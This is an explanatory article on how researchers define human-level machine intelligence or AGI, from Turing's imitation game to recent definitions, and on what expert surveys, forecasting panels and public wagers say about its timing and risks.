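# Human-level machine intelligence: how AI researchers and futurists define it and where they disagree

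## What "human-level" has meant since Turing

Human-level machine intelligence means a machine that matches people in intellectual ability. Alan Turing wrote about such machines in 1950, before the field of artificial intelligence had a name, and researchers have been defining them ever since. The most common name for the idea today is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Companies put it in their charters, survey researchers ask experts when it will arrive, and forecasters bet on the date, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Some mean a program that can converse as a person would, others a system that could do any paid job, or one that learns new skills as quickly as people do. A forecast that AGI will arrive by a given year can therefore be right under one definition and wrong under another.

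### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, which brings the game close to what people now call the Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

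Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes, so a machine that fooled people three times in ten would meet his forecast. Hugh Loebner offered $100,000 to the first program to pass a harder version. According to *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, the winner would have to fool half the judges over thirty minutes of free conversation, and interpret sound and pictures as well. "Passing the Turing test" can therefore mean quite different achievements, and large language models (neural networks trained mainly to predict text) have now passed some versions of the test.

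Turing had the players type their answers because he wanted a sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities, and his rules bar the interrogator from demanding practical demonstrations. The rules also reward resemblance to humans. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds, and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. A machine that gave the right sum at once would reveal itself. Turing conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does, and he called this objection a very strong one. He replied only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play the game well. Failing the game would therefore show little about whether a machine is intelligent, even though playing it well would be good evidence that it is.

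Hayes argues in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* that passing for human is not a sensible goal for the field. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, lists the usual complaints that the Turing test is too behavioral, too tied to language and not grounded in the physical world. Cohen also observes that the people who make these complaints tend to ask for even more demanding tests.

### Jobs instead of conversation

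Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed a more demanding test of this kind in 2005. To pass his "employment test", programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay. The share of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress toward passing. His sample list, which the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces, includes computer programmer, paralegal, financial examiner, dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs, and he replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

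Nilsson made the test easier by requiring only that machines be able to do the jobs, whether or not employers replace anyone, since many present jobs will disappear anyway. But *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes him as wanting general-purpose systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, rather than a special-purpose system for each occupation. If only the share of jobs counts, a large enough collection of narrow machines could pass the test without meeting that goal.

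His reply to the doubters is odd because, although humans collectively do all of those jobs, no single person does. MIRI notes that probably no one person could pass vocational exams for a long list of occupations, though unusually able people might pass most of them with a lifetime of training for each. Nilsson's test therefore compares one machine, or one kind of machine, with the whole workforce.

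### How AGI became the name

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to 1997, when Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can acquire general knowledge and reason with it. They could also serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence, from managing a mine to planning a battle. They did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious.

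The term did not spread from there. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and needed a title. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative, so Goertzel asked friends for ideas, and the AI researcher Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought the term "lacked a certain pizazz", he said in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), but he had nothing better. "Strong AI" was already in use, but philosophers had given it another meaning, and it implied that everybody else's systems were weak.

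The name "AGI" reflected a complaint that AI research had become too narrow. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, but Adams and colleagues point out that it could not readily apply that skill to anything else without substantial reprogramming. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, describes the term as an attempt to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone working on narrower problems.

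Mitchell also writes that common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks as it became clear that robots would go on struggling to handle objects. The term came to cover cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. These definitions no longer covered Gubrud's mines or Nilsson's dishwashers, and the change mostly went unannounced.

### The choices inside a definition

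Anyone who defines human-level intelligence has to decide whether the machine must match a typical adult, a professional, the best expert, or all experts together. They also have to decide which tasks it must do, how well and how reliably it must do them, and whether it must already be able to do them or only be able to learn them. Two further questions are whether the machine may cost more than the person it replaces and whether it matters how it works inside.

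Short definitions usually leave some of this unsaid. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds at least three hidden parameters in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The older proposals are more explicit, though none sets a limit on cost.

| Choice | Turing's game | Nilsson's employment test | Gubrud's AGI |
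|---|---|---|---|
| Reference human | A man answering in writing | The workforce, job by job | Whoever would otherwise do the work |
| Task range | Anything an interrogator can ask in text | Paid jobs, including manual ones | Industrial and military operations |
| Pass mark | The interrogator errs as often as with a human player | Acceptable performance | Usable in a person's place |
| Doing or learning | Doing, though Turing suggested building a "child" program and teaching it | The test counts doing; Nilsson's goal was learning | Both |
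| Cost | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Inner workings | Any digital computer will do | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

Whether a hypothetical machine that does legal work better than most lawyers but cannot load a dishwasher counts as human-level depends on the definition. Turing's game would not test whether it can load a dishwasher. On Nilsson's list, it can do the paralegal's job but not the dishwasher's, so it counts as progress but fails the full test. If the task range is "anything a person can do at a computer", the dishwasher is again irrelevant, but the machine must also be able to do accounts and edit video. If the reference human is the best lawyer alive, it may fail even at law. If the definition includes learning, it also matters how well the machine would handle an unfamiliar legal system after a few weeks of study. If the definition includes cost, it matters whether the machine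 costs more per hour than the lawyers.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, puts this dependence into mathematics. Let $\Pi(\tau,A;B)$ be the score of system $A$ on task $\tau$ with a resource budget $B$, and let $\mu$ be the mix of tasks. One measure of generality is then the average score

$$G_\mu(A;B)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[\Pi(\tau,A;B)].$$

Suppose the legal machine scores 0.9 on every legal task and 0 on every kitchen task, and the pass mark is 0.7. If nine tasks in ten are legal, its average is 0.81 and it passes. If the mix is even, its average is 0.45 and it fails. Majumdar also defines a stricter measure, the highest score that a system reaches on all but a small fraction of tasks. If that fraction is 5 percent, the machine scores 0 on the nine-in-ten mix and fails, because kitchen tasks make up 10 percent of it.

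Majumdar concludes that "human-level" is "a sociological comparison" rather than a definition, because people differ too much to supply one reference point, there is no canonical set of tasks, and human competence is tied to a narrow range of circumstances. This seems right about the phrase on its own, but the objection is weaker when someone specifies which humans, which tasks and what budget, as a careful survey question or wager can. The narrowness of human competence is also more of a problem for the word "general" than for "human-level". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a definition centered on humans cannot claim to be general. Goertzel had already granted that no real system is totally general, but held that some are more general than others.

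### Human-level, human-like and superintelligent

A machine can be human-level at a task, matching people's performance, without being human-like, or working as people do. Tests designed for people blur this distinction. Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that such tests rest on the assumption that whoever takes them shares the basic features of human intelligence. A person who passes the bar exam can almost certainly also take a phone message and notice that a client is upset, but passing the exam alone doesn't show that a machine can.

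Chess is the standard example of a task wrongly taken as a test of general intelligence. MIRI quotes Allen Newell and colleagues, who wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavor. In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good still thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us very close to machine "ultra-intelligence". Chess programs overtook the best human players about two decades later, but they did not have general intelligence. Grandmaster chess had looked like a good test because every grandmaster until then had been a person, with the other abilities people have.

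Superintelligence is a different level, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) defined as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Some writers use AGI to mean the same thing; *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a text from the US Marine Corps University, treats the two terms as synonyms. In Musser, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complains that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence or consciousness. Musser separates level from generality, giving the examples of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. On that view, AGI arrived years ago, though at a low level of ability.

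The distance between human-level and superintelligent also depends on how strictly human-level is defined. Gubrud expected that reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it, because the machine would not tire, would have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. Machine abilities are also uneven, so if a machine has to match people at every task, it will probably be far ahead at many of them by the time it matches people at its weakest. People who expect great danger soon after AGI may be thinking of such a machine, which is almost certainly not what people mean when they say AGI is already here.

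### Are the disputes about words?

In September 2026 OpenAI said that AGI had arrived or was close, while others still put it decades away. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion over whether AGI exists or is near to people using different definitions without distinguishing between them.

Aguilera Briones goes further and compares AGI with what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, which are terms from politics, art and morality that competent people keep disputing because applying them is partly a value judgment. The fit is partial, because Gallie's account requires the rival camps to share an agreed model case, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they do. Still, the comparison implies that better machines will not by themselves end the argument. To illustrate, Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are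 AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and judged it under several families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on levels of capability, psychological testing or efficiency of learning, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing labor. One person did all the scoring, so the example shows that verdicts can differ between definitions, but not whether other judges would reach the same ones.

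*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods for the research organization RAND, accepts part of this. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, since one is dating the first capable system and the other its consequences. But the review also reports that people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, reach very different conclusions about dates and risks even when they use the same definition. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzed thousands of pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk from AI and found that the two sides disagreed more often over predictions and causal mechanisms than over facts. A shared definition of AGI would not resolve most disagreements about predictions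 and mechanisms.

One way to tell whether two people disagree about the definition or about the machines is to drop the word and ask them about particular machines. If they agree on what the legal machine can do today and on when some successor will load the dishwasher, they disagree only about what to call it. A shared definition won't settle their dispute if one expects the dishwasher to be loaded in two years and the other in thirty, or if they agree on the year but disagree about whether people could still control the machine.

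## Surveys of AI experts: dates and risks under different definitions

Survey researchers can give everyone the same written definition before asking for a date, which people in a public argument rarely do. Three surveys since 2012 have done this with large groups of experts. Their definitions of human-level machine intelligence differ, and so do the dates, but a stricter definition has not reliably led to a later date. In the largest of the three, two definitions that look almost equivalent led to dates 69 years apart.

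### Three surveys and their definitions

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013, which was sent to about 550 people and drew 170 replies. Müller and Bostrom avoided the terms "human-level", which tended to put people off, and "artificial general intelligence", which belonged to a particular camp. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they couldn't say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained whether "most" meant most kinds of profession or the professions most people work in. The median estimates were a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075.

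Of the 170 replies, 72 came from people at two Oxford conferences on AGI, most of whom wanted the field to pursue AGI directly. The others came from a conference on the philosophy of AI (43), the Greek association of AI researchers (26) and a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI (29). The AGI group's median date was 2040, and the other groups' medians were between 2048 and 2050. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused to answer the questionnaire because he considered it biased.

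Earlier polls were smaller or vaguer, but one asked the same people about several definitions. In 2009, 21 people at an AGI conference estimated when there would be a 50 percent chance of a machine reaching each of three milestones: 2030 for passing a third-grade exam, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used a far larger and more representative sample. In October 2023 they wrote to some 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of them, or 15 percent, took part. The survey kept the name HLMI but redefined it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked respondents to leave out tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as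 serving on a jury, and to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone would use them. Their combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. The survey asked other respondents about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance by 2037 and a 50 percent chance only by 2116.

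The third survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Its members are scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry, and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records at predicting events. The institute asked them about AGI in April and May 2026 and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90 percent of each job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

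The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047. People will probably quote the 2050 figure without its condition, which makes it sound sooner than it is. As a rough guide, multiplying the experts' 80 percent by the 50 percent chance implied by a median year gives about a 40 percent chance by 2050, and the chance would pass 50 percent in the late 2050s.

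| | Müller and Bostrom | Grace and colleagues: tasks | Grace and colleagues: occupations | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of survey | 2012–13 | October 2023 | October 2023 | April–May 2026 |
| Reference human | A typical human | Human workers | Human workers | 90th-percentile professional |
| Task range | Most professions | Every task | Every occupation | 90 percent of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
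| Cost | No limit | Below human cost | Below human cost | Up to five times human cost |
| 50 percent date | 2040 | 2047 | 2116 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

In most respects, AGI as the institute defines it would be easier to build than the machine in Grace and colleagues' question about tasks. It need not do any physical work, it can fail at a tenth of the tasks, and it can cost several times as much as a person. The institute also asked its question two and a half years later, after much progress, yet its experts gave a later date. The institute's higher standard of human performance may explain some of the difference, but who was surveyed and how the question was asked probably matter at least as much.

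People who cite the surveys often describe the definitions imprecisely. In their review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues attach Müller and Bostrom's wording about a typical human to Grace and colleagues' results. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes the 2023 machine as doing every task better *or* more cheaply than people, a much lower bar than better *and* more cheaply. Even a footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary defines AGI by "the top human performance", a higher bar than the institute's 90th-percentile professional.

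### All tasks by 2047, all occupations by 2116

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, the 50 percent date for all occupations was more than sixty years later than the date for all tasks. The researchers assigned the two questions at random, so both groups of respondents should have had similar views. A job seems to be a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job. The answers conflict even over single jobs, since the group asked about occupations expected machines to take over AI research, and surgery, later than the other group expected them to take over every task.

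Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap. In the essay *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a former employee of AI Impacts, the organization behind the survey, considers possible explanations and finds none completely satisfactory.

Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". If researchers expected a war or a collapse to set science back by decades, that could explain the later date for occupations. But the dates for tasks are near enough that researchers would have to think such a disruption both likely and imminent. According to the essay, most respondents probably didn't read the wording that closely either.

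Respondents may also have thought about adoption when they read "full automation of labor", although they were instructed not to. They would then be predicting that employers will go on hiring people for more than fifty years after machines can do any job better and more cheaply. Some respondents may well believe this, but that doesn't explain why they would have ignored the instruction in one question and followed it in the other, though "full automation of labor" does sound more like a statement about the job market.

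A third possible explanation for the later dates for occupations is that "task" suggested only mental work, while "occupation" also suggested physical work, which may have to wait for better robots. The survey's data count against this. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents named an existing job they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and health care (56), and many of these are desk jobs. The survey's list of tasks also included folding laundry and wiring a house, so it did not restrict "task" to mental work.

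The examples that people saw first probably explain more. People asked about tasks had just considered four items from a list of 39, such as writing a history essay or assembling a LEGO set, and researchers as a group expected machines to manage all but six of the 39 within ten years. People asked about occupations had just considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then tried to think of the last job to be automated. Each group may have taken "all" to mean "everything like these". People may also think of a task as narrow and well specified, but of a job as including unwritten responsibilities. The essay's author suspects that the explanation has to do with what people imagine a task to be.

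If this explanation is right, respondents who happened to see hard tasks should have given later dates for all tasks than respondents who saw easy ones. The existing data could test this. A future survey could also ask the same people both questions, so that they would have to notice the conflict. The explanation would also mean that the 2047 date is partly a forecast about well-defined tasks, and that the 2116 date may be closer to what many people mean by AGI.

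The choice between the two dates matters because readers usually see only one of them. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Of the seven that gave either date, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both.

### How three numbers become a date

Another difference in wording had a smaller effect, but one that is harder to explain by the meaning of the words. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and asked how many years it would take to reach each. They gave the other half three periods, which for the question about tasks were 10, 20 and 40 years, and asked how likely machines were to reach the required level within each. The 50 percent date for all tasks was 17 years away for people who supplied years and 34 years away for people who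 supplied probabilities, although a person with a settled view should give the same forecast either way.

The same thing happened with simpler milestones. According to Adamczewski, the median respondent who was given the year 2043 gave machines a 50 percent chance of being able to do a retail salesperson's job by then. Among respondents who were asked to name the year themselves, about 85 percent thought the chance would reach 50 percent by 2043 or earlier. Neither form of the question is obviously the right one, so the published figure of 2047 combines answers to both.

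To blend them, Grace and colleagues first turned each person's three answers into a complete curve. Suppose that respondent $i$ gives probability $p_{ij}$ for year $t_{ij}$, with $j$ running from 1 to 3. They chose a curve $F_i$ from a standard family, the gamma distributions, to make the total squared error

$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\bigl(p_{ij}-F_i(t_{ij})\bigr)^2$$

as small as possible. $F_i(t)$ is then that person's estimated probability that the milestone arrives by year $t$. Next they averaged the curves of all $n$ respondents, year by year:

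$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t).$$

The headline date is the year in which $\bar F(t)$ reaches 50 percent.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often cannot pass through three points. Adamczewski found that one respondent had given 90 percent for a date 150 years away, while the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. But when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that fit every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

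The method of averaging matters more, because opinions are so divided. Suppose five people give probabilities of 2, 5, 10, 95 and 99 percent for some year. The mean is about 42 percent, which is not close to any of their answers, and the median is 10 percent. The real answers about occupations are split in roughly this way. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near zero and another near certainty. The year 2116 therefore reflects the balance between these two groups more than a typical expert's estimate. It is also partly an extrapolation, because the respondents who gave probabilities for all occupations gave none for dates beyond 2073.

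Among respondents who gave their answers in years, the median raw answer for a 50 percent chance was 20 years for all tasks and 70 years for all occupations, so the gap between the two doesn't come from the curve fitting.

Adamczewski treats the two questions as different wordings of one question and pools the answers, using medians instead of averages. This gives a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. Pooling at least stops people from quoting whichever date they prefer. But if respondents thought the questions were about different things, as the explanation from examples implies, 2073 is not a forecast of either.

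### Risk

All the surveys found substantial concern about very bad outcomes, but the level of concern depended heavily on who answered. Müller and Bostrom asked how HLMI, in their sense, would affect humanity in the long run. On average, respondents gave an 18 percent probability to the worst option, an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects). The average was 24 percent among people from the AGI conferences, 18 percent among those from the philosophers' conference, 8 percent among the most cited authors and 6 percent among the Greek researchers.

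Grace and colleagues asked nearly the same question in 2023, using their own, stricter definition of HLMI. Respondents gave an average probability of 9 percent to an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcome, close to what the most cited authors had given a decade earlier. The median was 5 percent, as in 2016 and 2022. Concern among ordinary AI researchers therefore seems to have been fairly steady, and the higher figure from 2012–13 is largely due to respondents from the AGI conferences.

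Responses varied widely around those averages. In 2023, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes. Grace and colleagues also asked three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the share giving at least 10 percent ranged from 41 to 51 percent. The 51 percent came from a version that asked only about people failing to control AI. The share was lower, at 47 percent, for a version that covered AI causing extinction or disempowerment in any way, even though this includes the narrower event. The extra detail in the narrower version may have made the danger easier to imagine.

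About 68 percent of the same researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

Respondents in academia and industry gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment, 5 percent. The median was 10 percent among people who took their first degree in Asia and 5 percent among those who took it in North America and Europe. It was 9 percent among respondents who had thought a lot about the question and 5 percent among those who had thought little about it. One table in the paper seems to show a far larger effect, with 71 percent of those who had thought a lot about the social impact of such machines giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance. That figure is best disregarded, because it can't be right if the median for that group was 5 percent, as another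 table shows.

Critics of the survey suspect that worried people were more likely to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace replies that the invitations mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, and that the median risk estimate stays at 5 percent among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. This is a good answer to the charge that activists produced the result. Grace concedes that it is unclear how much of the 5 percent is extinction and how much is another permanent loss of human power.

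Other groups have given very different answers. In a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues summarize, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports much higher estimates from a Harvard audience that answered a version of the 2023 question. The audience's average before the event was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the AI researchers, but these people had chosen to attend an event on existential risk and were not a random sample.

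The wording of a question can affect the answers even more than the choice of respondents. In an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5 percent. Others saw the odds of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues also report a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude for the risk from AI.

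If AI researchers are equally suggestible, a median of 5 percent means very little. Grace doubts that they are. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, so an answer of 5 is hard to explain this way. Many respondents also gave 10 percent or more, and those answers can't all be attempts to express tiny probabilities. The experiment also changed the format and the examples at once, and the lightning figures may have lowered people's answers just as the percentage format raised them. It would be rash to trust either number from the experiment, but it does give a good reason to treat the 5 percent as a sign that many researchers take the danger seriously, not as a measurement of the danger.

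Respondents also estimated how quickly machines would move beyond the human level. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median 10 percent chance that superintelligence would follow HLMI within two years and a 75 percent chance that it would follow within thirty. The most cited authors gave lower figures of 5 and 50 percent. In 2023 Grace and colleagues got 10 and 60 percent for machines "vastly better" than people at all professions. It is surprising that both surveys had a two-year median of 10 percent, because Grace and colleagues started from a machine that already does every task better than human workers, which needs less improvement than Müller and Bostrom's machine that matches a typical human at most professions.

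### Predicting what the panel will say

For its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked its experts what percentage of the panel would, at that time, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer was 23 percent for the rapid scenario, in which AI writes prizeworthy novels and develops new cures for cancer on its own. But *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, treated this predicted share of the panel as a probability, reporting that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid progress.

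Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Likewise, an expert would answer "30 percent" whether they were 51 percent or 99 percent sure that 30 percent of the panel would choose the slow scenario.

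The two readings match if everyone expects the panel to be unanimous, because a 23 percent chance that all the panelists choose "rapid" gives an expected share of 23 percent. But nobody should expect this panel to be unanimous. Bouchard thought even the slow scenario was close to AGI, since in it AI does about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived in 2025. With this much disagreement about the present, a divided vote in 2030 would be weak evidence of how fast AI had progressed.

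Murphy defended the method of judging the answers against the panel's later opinion, arguing that it lets the institute reward good forecasters on a question that has no objective answer. The institute had still corrected the report by early December 2025, and it now gives 23 percent as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard also objected that the experts had no scenario in which progress stalls, which could push all their answers upward. Murphy replied that "best match" covers slower progress too. That is logically true, but it doesn't show that the choice of scenarios had no effect on the answers.

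The institute doesn't repeat the mistake in its 2026 AGI question, because it asks directly for the probability that most panelists will agree. But the answers still depend on the panel's opinion as well as on machines. An expert who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks colleagues will take five years to admit it should answer 2050.

### Newer surveys, and how the forecasts have fared

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still listed the results as "coming soon". A more recent survey suggests that opinion about the pace of research has shifted. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked which pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's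 future, and 35 percent chose a slower pace and 39 percent a faster one. The questions are too different for an exact comparison.

Some surveys also ask how AGI might come about. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who doubts scaling can still expect AGI early if they expect new ideas soon, though people often cite this result as evidence that AGI is far away. Experts' predictions about methods haven't been especially accurate either. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most to HLMI, 48 percent of respondents picked cognitive science and 40 percent picked artificial neural networks, which nearly all of today's leading systems use.

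None of the dates for human-level machines can be checked yet, but some of the smaller forecasts from 2023 can. Grace and colleagues' respondents thought that by 2028 AI had at least an even chance of building a payment-processing website from scratch and of fine-tuning a language model without help. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so AI has very probably reached both milestones early.

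The survey's combined forecast for when AI would be able to do every human task was 2047, yet its forecast for one such task, solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics without further human input, was later. The problems in question included the Millennium Prize problems. Most of the people who gave a date for every task had not seen the question about open problems, so the mismatch does not mean that many individuals contradicted themselves. But a forecast for every task depends on knowing which tasks will come last, and these respondents may not have had the hardest ones in mind.

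Experts have sometimes moved their forecasts later. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, 15 had later expected dates by 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey in which respondents who had also taken part in 2016 moved their 50 percent date for HLMI from 2062 to 2076. The move toward earlier dates is recent, and the largest change between surveys came in the year after ChatGPT's release, when the date for all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047.

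AI came close to one of the 2026 panel's year-end forecasts within weeks. The institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, a new measurement put one model at 3.1 hours.

Accurate short-term forecasts of AI progress do not necessarily show whose date for human-level machines to believe. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* looks back at people who volunteered forecasts for 2025. They mostly expected fast progress, with a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, and their benchmark forecasts for the year were about right. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that respondents who expected such machines by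 2030 predicted the year's progress about as well as those who expected them later. People can agree on how quickly benchmark scores will rise and still disagree about how much those scores have to do with human-level intelligence.

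## Wagers and forecasting questions that fix the test in advance

People who disagree about when human-level machines will arrive can agree on a test and wait for the result. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor did this in 2002. The forecasting site Metaculus has had a public question on AGI since 2020. In 2024, the AI critic Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. All three are still open, but AI systems have already met enough of their requirements to start arguments about whether the tests measure the right things.

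### Kurzweil and Kapor's rules

In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor bet that none will. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

Turing's paper leaves out most of the details needed for a bet on his test, so Kurzweil (2002) supplies them in *A wager on the Turing test*. A committee of three runs the test, with one member for each side and a third chosen by those two to represent the middle ground. The committee picks three judges and three human competitors. The judges must not know the competitors, even by reputation. Each judge interviews the machine and each of the three people by text for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours per trial. All four candidates try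 to seem human, and all may invent a life story.

Afterwards, each judge says whether each candidate is a person or a machine, and ranks the four from least to most human. To pass, the machine has to fool at least two of the three judges. Its median rank must also equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three people. Even if the judges couldn't tell the machine from the people and ranked all four at random, the machine would meet this second requirement in only 9 out of 16 trials, or about 56 percent.

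Kurzweil can call for a test at any time before the final one in 2029 if he finds the money for it, so he may get several attempts. The rules require at least three trials in each session but don't specify how many the machine must pass. The committee may have to set that number, which could decide the bet.

Kapor (2002) argues in *Why I Think I Will Win* that the judges can ask about anything in human experience or imagination, and that people answer such questions by drawing on their bodies, emotions and years of living in the world. Kapor could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam or winning a quiz show, because those depend on recalling facts, but not impersonating a person across that whole range.

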